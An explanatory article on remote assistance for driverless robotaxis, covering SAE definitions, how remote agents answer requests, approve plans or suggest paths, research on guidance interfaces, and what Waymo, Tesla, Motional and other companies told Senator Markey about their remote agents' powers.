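# Remote assistance for driverless robotaxis: how remote staff answer questions, approve plans and suggest paths

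## What remote assistance is and how it differs from remote driving

In remote assistance, a person in a distant operations centre helps a driverless vehicle while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. In a typical exchange, a driverless taxi comes up behind construction equipment that blocks its lane. Workers have sprayed temporary lane lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the taxi is not normally allowed to drive. The taxi waits and sends the operations centre a request with camera images and other sensor data. Someone there reviews them and replies that the taxi can use the shoulder. The software then steers the taxi along the temporary lines and around the equipment. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group that writes guidance on driverless vehicles, outlined a similar example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines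 Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

The remote agent, the person in the operations centre, never steered or braked. Companies therefore call this remote assistance, not remote driving, and engineers have defined the difference fairly precisely.

### The definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its April 2021 revision added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", according to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

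To understand remote assistance or remote driving, one needs the concept of the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. Following the standard, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into steering and controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole task "on a sustained basis", as the standard puts it (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). A robotaxi's ADS does this with no human driver to fall back on, but only inside its operational design domain, which is the places, weather, times of day and kinds of road its engineers designed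 it for.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the chance of a crash. Brettin and colleagues point out that such a stop may still carry more risk than people would accept. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. That fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

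Section 3.23 of the standard defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remotely located human to a vehicle in driverless operation. Its purpose is to let the trip continue when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Section 3.24 defines remote driving as performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, or performing the fallback when the ADS fails or leaves its domain. Braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear all count, so a person who only operates the brake remotely is still driving.

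Companies still found that outsiders confused remote assistance with remote driving. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, saw a need for guidance that distinguished assistance from remote control, and that it led the consortium's work on the definitions. The consortium published the result in November 2023 as a 25-page best practice (AVSC, 2023). The document covers guidance, suggestions and recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle" and lists triggers, the conditions in which a vehicle may request help.

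Aurora's reply is one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. In Waymo's reply, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described a real case in which the ADS stayed in charge. A remote agent suggested a path to a stuck Waymo, but the ADS had detected a cyclist who would soon be in that path and held the car back. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed merging back onto the road, and the car drove on.

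### Where the line falls

The standard's wording makes it unclear whether classifying an object for the ADS counts as remote assistance. Suppose the ADS detects a dark patch on the road but cannot classify it, and a remote agent can see that it is a shadow. Telling the ADS this seems like advice, but recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform alone. The 2021 *Taxonomy and Survey* gives object classification as an example of remote assistance, but adds in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the agent cannot provide the classification to the ADS.

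Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying human input according to where it enters the vehicle's software. They divide the software into three stages: "sense", which builds a picture of the surroundings; "plan", which chooses a manoeuvre and a path; and "act", which controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that enters at "sense" or "plan" is assistance, while input that goes straight to "act" is driving. The remote agent's equipment doesn't affect the classification. An agent who used a steering wheel to steer around the dark patch on the screen would still be assisting if the vehicle's software used that movement only as a sign that the patch was a real obstacle.

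An engineer can apply this test by inspecting the system, without relying on job titles or photographs of workstations. But the test covers control, not influence, so a path suggestion, which enters at the "plan" stage, counts as assistance even when the ADS follows it exactly. Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, complained roughly that agents make major decisions about where the vehicle goes next, even if they may not hold the wheel. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies United Nations rules on automated driving, allows this kind of influence. Under the proposal, people outside the vehicle can support tactical functions, such as the choice of a manoeuvre, as long as the ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task.

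Under the definition used by Britain's standards body, a person who watches the road from afar in order to step in at once for safety is driving remotely, even before intervening. BSI (2023) adopted this definition from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A company whose staff watched its vehicles, ready to press a stop button, could therefore describe them as monitors in the United States but would have to call them drivers in Britain.

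Waymo also uses remote assistance more broadly than the American definition describes. SAE's definition covers situations the ADS "cannot manage", but McNamara wrote that Waymo's vehicles send requests in ambiguous situations even if the ADS could proceed with confidence, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Some requests, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean, have nothing to do with driving. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often vehicles get stuck.

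### Why the difference matters

A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken video link for as long as the vehicle moves, and can drive only one vehicle at a time. A car at 30 miles an hour covers more than 13 metres each second. If the video arrives half a second late, the car is already nearly 7 metres beyond where the driver sees it, and it travels further before the driver's steering command reaches it. McNamara gave this sensitivity to delay as the reason Waymo has never used remote driving.

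In remote driving, losing the connection is worse than having a slow one. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle whose ADS cannot handle a construction site, so a remote operator drives it through. Halfway through, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the vehicle. The ADS can't be relied on to stop it properly either, because it is outside its operational design domain. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

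Remote assistance tolerates more delay than remote driving because the ADS keeps driving, or keeps the vehicle stationary, while the agent thinks. An answer that comes five seconds late should not cause serious harm. McNamara described exchanges that typically last seconds, after which the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any vehicle. Sharing agents this way allows a small staff to support a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Driving whole trips remotely would take one person for every moving vehicle.

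The AVSC goes further and classes remote assistance as not safety-critical, since agents have no duty to notice a danger and intervene. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, accepted this reading in AutoVision News. He thinks frequent requests might be a problem for a company's costs, but not for safety. He would worry about a vehicle that should send a request but doesn't, "driving confused without realizing it".

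That seems right for a vehicle inside its operational design domain, but it is less convincing once an agent's advice leads the vehicle out of it. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent who marks an area as drivable even though the ADS has detected an object there. The ADS may then disregard the object, so its collision avoidance can no longer be trusted in that spot. They hold that the agent must keep watching until the vehicle has passed through the area, which briefly ties one person to one vehicle again.

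Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Tesla wrote that its remote agents may drive a vehicle directly, at low speed and as a last resort.

### Remote agents, rider support and field crews

Passengers in a stopped Waymo robotaxi may well hear a human voice, usually that of someone in rider support. Waymo tells riders that support staff will call through the car's speakers or the rider's phone and explain whether the car can continue on its own. If it cannot, they send a roadside crew and stay on the line until it arrives. The crew parks nearby and unlocks the doors from outside, and one member gets into the driver's seat. Motional, a robotaxi company that runs its remote operations from Las Vegas, also sends field staff when its remote agents cannot resolve a situation and the vehicle has to stay where it is.

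In March, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported a case that shows the three roles under pressure. A police officer who needed to move a Waymo got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. While in contact with Waymo, the officer then took almost a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car manually into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes. The remote staff could talk the officer through the process, but they could not drive the car themselves. Waymo assigns such work to its Event Response Team, senior remote agents in the United States who deal with police, collisions and towing.

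Other companies divide the work differently. At Tesla, the remote agents who help the vehicle also speak with passengers over two-way audio. The AVSC guidance treats remote assistance, customer support, monitoring and dispatching (choosing destinations and start times) as separate functions, even when one person performs several of them. Job titles don't reliably show who provides remote assistance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, employs "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Motional wrote to Markey that it uses no "Remote Assistance Operators" but then described a service that does much the same thing.

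### How the practice became widely known

Carmakers proposed remote help of this kind well before robotaxis carried many passengers. In January 2017 Nissan presented a system called Seamless Autonomous Mobility, which drew on software from NASA. A person in a control centre would draw a path around an obstruction, and the car would follow it. Aurora has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, used remote agents to support its cars until it halted driverless operations in October 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

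Waymo described its system, then called "fleet response", in a May 2024 blog post. The company compared the service to phoning a friend. The post acknowledged that fleet response "can influence the Waymo Driver's path", as quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. The Waymo Driver is the company's name for its ADS. Agents could indicate which lane to take or propose a path for the vehicle to consider.

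Few people outside the industry paid attention to remote assistance until 4 February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Markey, who had sent written questions to the companies the day before, got Peña to confirm that some of the agents work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance," Peña said. "They do not remotely drive the vehicles." Markey objected that an agent so far away might act on outdated information, that the arrangement created a risk of cyberattacks, and that nobody knew whether the agents held American driving licences.

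Much of the coverage treated the testimony as a confession. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, replied that the practice had been public for almost two years, and that a vehicle that can detect the limits of its own software is better designed than one that guesses. Miller did fault Waymo and its competitors for preferring not to draw attention to their remote staff, and that criticism has some merit. The 2024 post explained the method, but Peña had no breakdown of where the agents worked when senators asked for one, and Waymo published its figure of 70 agents on duty only on 17 February, after the hearing. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published a second best practice, on how companies should train and assess remote agents.

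### The size of the fleet

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not publish vehicle counts by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere, including a few hundred vehicles in Austin, about 100 in Dallas and dozens in Denver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

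The latest figure for Waymo's whole fleet is 4,000 vehicles, a third more than in February, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 19 October 2026). Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in just over ten weeks.

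## From a vehicle's request to its next move

Most of what outsiders know about the exchange between a Waymo vehicle and a remote agent comes from Waymo's 2024 blog post *Fleet response*, which compared the service to phoning a friend, and McNamara's letter to Senator Markey.

### What triggers a request

Waymo's usual example is a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The ADS can detect the cones but may not be able to tell which lane the workers meant to close, so the vehicle asks an agent to confirm. An emergency vehicle at work in the road, a blocked street, a traffic light without power or a suspected collision can also prompt a request.

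Companies rarely publish how often each trigger occurs, but Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It attributed the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they suggest that the software got better at passing obstacles, but they don't show whether Motional's vehicles ask for help less often overall.

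California requires companies testing an ADS to report disengagements, which occur when the system switches off or a test driver takes over. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) drew on an analysis of 2,629 disengagements from December 2020 to November 2021. Object detection caused 708 of them and path planning 669. The researchers judged that a remote person could help with both, and also when the software could not find the lanes or work out the car's position. A remote person could not fix the 137 failures of actuators, the parts that steer and brake the car. The figures are a fair guide to where the software of the time had trouble, but because most of the test cars had a safety driver on board, they are a poor guide to how often robotaxis request help today.

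Companies also change what remote agents can help with as they update their vehicles. For example, Waymo enabled more remote assistance for vehicles that enter a freeway construction zone, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In the same recall, it updated the software of its whole driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June.

### Who answers, and what they see

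Waymo passes each request only to an available agent certified for that type of request. If an agent logs out for a break, the system gives the work to someone else. Agents earn certifications one at a time by passing tests, and their accounts open only the tools they are certified to use. An agent who can check whether a cabin is empty may therefore be unable to propose a path. At any given moment, fewer agents must be able to answer a difficult request than are on duty, though Waymo doesn't publish the breakdown.

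Tesla's agents cannot connect to a car of their own choosing either. They watch a queue of requests, and internal software assigns them.

Once connected, a Waymo agent can view live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS detects around the car. The agent can also rewind the video, which matters because they join without knowing what has just happened. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) tested a touchscreen interface with 14 people, most of whom had experience operating vehicles remotely. One participant compared joining a session to landing from nowhere. A few seconds of earlier video might show that a police officer has just waved other cars past, or that the truck ahead has only now put on its hazard lights.

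The three-dimensional picture can help the agent see why the car has stopped, for example if it contains a solid object where the video shows only a cloud of steam. Zoox also shows its agents the ADS's planned action and lets them hear audio from the vehicle's microphones. Motional gives its agents exterior views only and no cabin audio.

User studies have drawn complaints of both too much information and too little. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) describes a workstation with six screens and a touchscreen. The touchscreen had a bird's-eye map with the vehicle's planned path, which the agent could change by placing points. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) note that some feedback on this design was that the amount of information was overwhelming. They also describe a project in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and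 complained of too little information. Those participants wanted an all-round view and could not tell when a truck would be able to drive itself again.

Six of Tener and Lanir's 14 participants also asked for an all-round view in some situations, and five wanted cameras or a scene they could move themselves. Agents seem to want to choose a view quickly rather than see every view at once.

### The kinds of answer

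Some answers only give the ADS a fact. The agent confirms which lane the cones close, or that a traffic light is out, and the ADS uses this information to plan its driving as usual.

Marking a lane as closed has a little more influence on the car's route. Waymo calls this influence indirect because the agent hasn't told the car where to go, but a car that treats its lane as closed has to find another. An agent can also ask for a particular lane. Motional gives the example of a crowded pick-up area, where an agent might request two lane changes in a row so that the vehicle can use an outer lane instead of waiting for traffic to clear.

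In other cases the vehicle sends its own plan for approval. When a Motional vehicle meets unusual traffic controls, it stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, and the agent either approves it or suggests a different one. Approval is hard to rank by how much influence it gives the agent. The agent adds nothing to the plan, but approving it can allow a manoeuvre that the ADS would not have made by itself. At May Mobility, for example, agents approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

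Agents have the most influence when they propose a path, because they choose the route through the scene and the ADS decides only whether and when to follow it. Waymo reserves path suggestions for its most complex situations.

### How the ADS checks an answer

None of these answers moves the car directly. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and its system blocks expired commands. Motional's ADS checks the scene again at the moment of execution and does not proceed if it detects an object in the path. Waymo designs its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and, according to McNamara, confirms in every software release cycle that the system performs as designed.

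In the case McNamara described to Markey, the car was making such a check when it held back for a cyclist. One of the videos in Waymo's 2024 post shows this. A caption in the post appears to describe the same scene, in which a truck needs room to get through a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's vehicles do not normally drive across private driveways, so the agent guides the car to make more space. The car reverses once the cyclist is out of the way, then merges after the agent makes a second proposal.

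In this case, the agent recognised that the situation justified an exception to the car's normal behaviour. The ADS handled the timing, so the agent did not need to notice the cyclist. This fits McNamara's statement that Waymo does not rely on its agents to avoid collisions, but it is a single example that Waymo chose to publish. Waymo keeps confidential the share of exchanges in which an agent's input changes the vehicle's plan, so outsiders cannot tell how often the ADS follows, delays or refuses a suggestion.

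The check also works better for paths than for factual answers. The ADS can check a proposed path for obstacles using its own sensor data. But it requests facts, such as which lane the cones close, when that data is unclear, so it has much less to check the answer against. A wrong answer may therefore be harder to catch than a badly drawn path. In Austin, for example, an agent wrongly answered a question about a stopped school bus.

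McNamara does not say that the agent must watch the manoeuvre to its end before returning to the pool. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the agent confirms the final path, watches the vehicle follow it, and can intervene if something goes wrong before the vehicle disconnects. This is closer to what Shi and colleagues want when an agent has overruled the vehicle's view of an obstacle. It takes more staff time, but the agent in Waymo's video presumably had to stay for the second proposal anyway.

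### Whether the vehicle waits

Waymo has given two accounts of what its vehicles do before an answer arrives, and they seem to conflict. McNamara wrote to Markey that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers and keeps making decisions in the meantime. Less than three weeks earlier, Waymo (2026) had told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service in the state, that its vehicles treat junctions with unpowered traffic lights as four-way stops. In some cases, however, the vehicles ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

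Both accounts can be true if some requests keep the vehicle from moving until a reply arrives and others do not. Programmers would call the first kind "blocking", though Waymo does not use the term here.

When the ADS suspects a collision, it sends a non-blocking request. It asks an agent to confirm that a collision happened, but Waymo designs it to pull over with or without the confirmation. The question about cones may often be non-blocking too, because a vehicle that asks from a distance can keep driving and may get a clear enough view to resolve the question before anyone replies. The request at the dark traffic light is blocking, because the vehicle waits before the junction until it has an answer. Some cases are probably in between, such as a car that continues in its lane while it waits for permission to use the shoulder.

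This is consistent with McNamara's point that the ADS stays in control. When a car waits at a dark junction, its ADS is still in control and has decided not to go yet.

Even if the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests, many cars can still be waiting for an agent. In a hypothetical fleet that sends 1,000 requests an hour, the ADS resolves 900 before anyone answers and leaves 100 for agents. If a power cut adds 400 requests from dark junctions, all of them blocking, and the ADS still resolves 900, it has resolved 64% of the 1,400 requests. That is still most of them, but the number that need an agent has risen from 100 to 500. To judge how much a fleet depends on its agents, a reader needs to know how many requests block movement and how long each of those lasts. Waymo has not published either number.

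Waymo told the commission that, without an expert's review of each stop, it could not be certain in every case whether the vehicle had needed an agent's help to proceed. Some vehicles may therefore have waited for an agent's answer when they could have proceeded safely without it.

Companies can choose which requests block movement and what happens if nobody replies. Motional's vehicles usually stop, or slow to a very low speed, before they ask. Aurora cannot leave a truck stopped in a freeway lane, so it requires its trucks to stay safe even if no agent responds. According to Interiano, the truck would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. After the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo reduced the need for blocking requests by creating a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Vehicles in a marked region have more context, so they send fewer requests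 about traffic lights.

### Drawing a path, choosing one or correcting the map

When giving the vehicle a fact is not enough, the agent needs a way to show it what to do. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ mainly in how much of the planning the person takes over. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by the part of the driving software that the person replaces or works with.

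In trajectory guidance, the person specifies a path and the speed along it, and the vehicle follows it. Because the person has to perceive the scene and do all the planning, this method can help even when the vehicle's own perception has failed, and Majstorović and colleagues class it as remote driving. In one early version, the person supplied a few metres of path at a time, and the car stopped at the end of each piece unless another had arrived. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) calls this constant need for new pieces a significant drawback and proposes longer paths entered with a mouse and keyboard as one remedy.

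Waypoint guidance is less demanding for the agent, who clicks a series of points on a map or camera image. Software joins the points into a path, and the vehicle plans its own movement along it, deviating somewhat if needed to avoid obstacles it detects. In one variant, the agent's clicks define a corridor, and the vehicle plans its path within it. In another, a person drives a simulated car through a virtual copy of the scene, and the real car follows the recorded points. This uses the person's driving skills without giving them direct control of the real car. Waypoint guidance works fairly well despite network delay, but the car may have to stop and start as it waits for the next set of points.

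In interactive path planning, also called collaborative planning, the computer draws possible paths and the agent picks one. The vehicle first builds a grid map of the free space around it. An algorithm called a rapidly-exploring random tree then grows branches outward from the car's position and keeps those the car could drive, which produces many paths. Many of these are nearly identical, so the software groups similar paths and shows the agent only the best of each group, judged by criteria such as smoothness. The software then adjusts the chosen path to keep clear of obstacles, and the car drives along it.

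This method needs a vehicle whose perception and planning still work. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) points out that the method also ties the agent's tool closely to the vehicle's software, which makes the tool harder to use with a different automated driving system.

In perception modification, the agent corrects the vehicle's model of the scene, and the ADS then plans the path as usual. The agent sees the detected objects and the grid map in a three-dimensional view overlaid with video. If the car has stopped for an obstacle that isn't there, the agent draws a polygon around the spot and marks it as free space. The method is quick, but it carries the risk Shi and colleagues described, that a wrong answer may lead the ADS to disregard a real obstacle.

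#### What experts expected

Brecht and colleagues asked eight specialists from industry and research to compare these four methods with two kinds of remote driving. The specialists watched videos of five simulated situations and rated each method on a five-point scale for speed, the risk from human error, tolerance of a poor network, mental demand and how well the person could control the outcome.

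Perception modification ranked first for speed, network tolerance and low mental demand. Collaborative planning ranked second on all three and first for limiting the harm from human error. Both did badly on control, because an agent generally cannot change a decision after sending it. The experts assumed that an agent using either method could disconnect immediately after answering, so part of the methods' speed advantage depends on nobody watching the manoeuvre.

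The rankings changed a lot with the situation. Perception modification came first when bad weather made the car detect an object that did not exist, but last at an unmapped construction site and for a left turn across busy traffic. Half the experts thought it could not solve the left turn because the car's perception had no error to correct. For that turn they preferred remote driving, especially "shared control", in which a person steers and brakes remotely while software overrides dangerous inputs.

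Shared control also ranked first overall because the experts thought it would work in the widest range of situations, although the assistance methods did better on four of the five criteria. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend giving operators shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. Waymo has ruled out remote driving, so its vehicles must handle a busy left turn by waiting, taking another route or, as a last resort, getting help from a roadside crew.

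These ratings are weak evidence because they came from only eight people, who had not used all six methods on the same task and were rating what they imagined each would be like.

#### What happened when people tried them

Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide automated cars through road works on a simulated three-lane road, using three of the methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing waypoints and choosing among suggested paths. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote control. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through a 600-metre stretch. Each person used every method with each number of cars, handling 30 requests in total.

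Colley and colleagues treat drawing as assistance because the simulated car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions by itself. The 2022 survey had classed it as remote driving.

| Measure | Drawing a path | Placing waypoints | Choosing a suggested path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of inputs per car, at the initial zoom | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Distance from lane centre, added up over time | 570 | 471 | 290 |
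| Distance from lane centre, adjusted for progress | 130 | 132 | 96 |
| Workload on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 58 | 65 | 82 |

Participants did best on every measure in the table when they chose a path, and they clearly preferred that method. They left the most requests unresolved when they drew paths, and the gap widened sharply with four cars at once. Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

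The first measure of lane position adds up the error ten times a second for every active request, so both slow and inaccurate methods score worse. By this measure, choosing a path produced about half as much error as drawing one. The second measure compares cars at the same point along the road, and there choosing a path produced only about a quarter less error than drawing. Setting waypoints was no more accurate than drawing on the second measure, though participants found it easier.

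The simulation also favoured the winning method because it always offered sensible paths, assuming that the car could still plan but lacked either legal permission or enough confidence to go ahead. A real car may ask for help because it has found no usable path, and then the agent has nothing to choose from. Colley and colleagues also left out network delay. Their participants were beginners with only a short introduction, and some asked for a way to reverse the car, which the tool already offered. People who do the work every day might draw or place points much faster, so the size of the differences may not carry over to a real operations centre.

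Tener and Lanir studied a simpler kind of input, buttons for commands such as "Bypass from Left". The screen would show the commands that suited the problem, with the full list in another tab. In video calls of about 90 minutes, 14 participants clicked through a prototype of 175 screens to deal with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road. All but one thought that guiding a vehicle this way was realistic and desirable, which is fairly encouraging because many of them had learned remote operation in the army with a steering wheel and pedals. One participant estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would still need remote driving.

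The prototype used prepared images, so the study could not measure how quickly or accurately people would resolve live requests, but it did reveal problems with the commands. Several participants wanted "Progress Slowly" to be clearer, and one asked whether the car would creep forward and stop, or travel a fixed distance first. If an agent and the ADS interpret such a command differently, the car could end up in the middle of a junction. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that developers must formalise guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. Another participant objected to drawn paths because they stay fixed while the street changes. For example, a delivery van may leave before an agent finishes drawing a route around it.

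## What each company allows its remote agents to do

The seven companies that answered Senator Markey differ in which of these inputs they allow their agents. All of them let an agent influence where a vehicle goes next. Tesla and Waymo have also built tools that let an agent move a stopped vehicle more directly, though Waymo's is much more limited. The table below is based on the companies' letters of February and March 2026 and is ordered roughly from least to most direct influence.

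| Company | What an agent can send | Can an agent move the vehicle directly? | What the ADS does with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Information and advice | No | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | No | Overrides risky input |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's proposed choice, or a suggestion | No | Accepts, adjusts, delays or rejects it |
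| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | No | Decides whether and how to use it |
| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | No | Checks the scene again before moving |
| Waymo | Facts, lane closures and suggested paths | Only at 2 mph, to leave a fast lane | Can refuse suggestions; unclear for the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path or destination, short nudges | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Grants direct control and caps the speed |

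The information in each row comes from the company itself, and only Waymo reported an outside check of its whole programme. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance and spent several days at one of its centres. The auditors examined, among other things, whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as driving. According to McNamara, they confirmed that Waymo follows the AVSC's guidance.

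The table also doesn't show which powers agents use rarely and which they use every day. Outsiders can't tell, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey from 31 March 2026.

### Agents who only advise

When a Motional agent replaces the vehicle's plan with two lane changes in a row, the ADS still finds each gap, times each move and steers. Agents have more power at an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, where they may "direct" a vehicle to move or to stop safely, according to Samuel Wempe, who handles the company's government relations. Wempe added that the ADS carries out the manoeuvre in every case and cannot cede driving authority to anyone. An instruction to stop is hard to describe as advice. SAE counts braking as driving, so Motional's agents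 are assisting rather than driving only because the ADS works the brakes.

According to Markey's office, Motional's vehicles typically had a person on board to supervise them in early 2026, so the company has had less chance than Waymo to test its method in an empty car. Motional keeps the plans that agents have reviewed and uses them as training data, which may make similar requests less likely later.

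May Mobility's agents mostly approve or refuse actions outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The company gave Markey no examples, but one might be crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van. Agents cannot access the electronic systems that steer and brake the vehicle.

The ADS's check of the manoeuvre probably has the same gap as its check of factual answers. The ADS can detect whether the oncoming lane is empty, but it is less able to tell whether the van has broken down or is waiting in a queue, which may be why it sent the request.

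Zoox's TeleGuidance agents can see the ADS's intended action, so they can judge the plan as well as the scene. If the ADS already plans to pass an obstacle on the sensible side, the agent needs to do little. Otherwise, the agent can assess the scene for the ADS or suggest a path.

Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet". Waymo says its own agents don't monitor its vehicles. Even with this monitoring, Zoox's agents probably fall outside the British definition of remote driving, because they join only when the automated driving system sends a request and have no duty to prevent a collision.

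Nuro revealed the least, saying that its agents provide "limited, structured input" within strict boundaries and that its ADS overrides anything that could create a risk. The word "structured" suggests that agents choose from a fixed set of answers rather than draw a path, but James Owens, the company's chief legal officer, withheld the details because he said they could create security vulnerabilities. Aurora's agents give its trucks information and advice, much as a dispatcher would for a human driver.

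All of these companies promise that the ADS will reject bad advice, but Zoox's promise is broader than Waymo's, which specifically covers unsafe path suggestions. Nalevanko wrote that even if an agent's video or audio were out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This claim seems too strong for factual answers, because the ADS often has little to check them against.

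Cruise seems to have given its agents about the same powers as Waymo did. In November 2023, shortly after the company halted driverless service, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that many requests were quick confirmations that a car could proceed. He said others took longer because an agent had to guide the car through a difficult scene, and that the cars resolved many requests themselves before anyone looked at them. Cruise said at the time that its agents helped cars find a way through and did not control them remotely. If guidance could not free a car, it had to wait for someone to come and move it.

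### Agents who can drive

Tesla gives its agents the widest powers of the seven companies. According to Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, when the ADS or a rider requests help, an agent can advise the car, change its path, set a new destination or waypoint, lock or unlock the doors and reboot systems. The agent can also order a "nudge", a short, slow move forward or backward. The agent can take direct control only after every other measure has failed.

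A nudge is close to the line between assistance and driving. The agent is assisting if the ADS plans the move and brakes for anything in the way, but is briefly driving if the command goes straight to the motor and steering. Steakley did not say which happens.

A remote agent can take direct control only if the ADS grants access and the system confirms that the connection is good and the vehicle is healthy. The system then limits acceleration and caps speed at 10 mph.

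Steakley gave two versions of the condition for taking control of a car. In one, an agent can do so only at 2 mph or less, and in the other, only when the car is stationary. The difference matters mainly when the car is still moving. If it were creeping towards a tram track, for example, only the first version would let an agent take over before it stopped.

Tesla has the function so that an agent can promptly move a car out of what Steakley called "a compromising position", without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach the scene.

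Tesla doesn't publish how often agents take control, so crash reports to NHTSA are the main public evidence of when they do. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) states that by October 2026 the reports included five crashes with a remote person in control, all at less than 10 mph. The three crashes since Steakley's letter began in the sort of place it describes. One car had stopped at the end of a dead-end road in Houston, another was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV in Dallas, and the third was in an Austin alley with a utility pole on one side and a dumpster on the other.

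An earlier takeover fits the description of a last resort less well. In January 2026 an employee riding in a Tesla in Austin asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over the driving. The short report doesn't show what else the operator had tried. Tesla may also have tightened its rules in the two months before Steakley's letter.

Tesla's wording makes remote driving easy to miss. In its report on the Houston crash, Tesla described the ADS as "being supported remotely" by a "remote assistance operator". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) noted that Tesla also entered "Remote" as the driver type, for the first time in its 22 robotaxi reports. That entry is closer to the SAE definition of remote driving than the description is.

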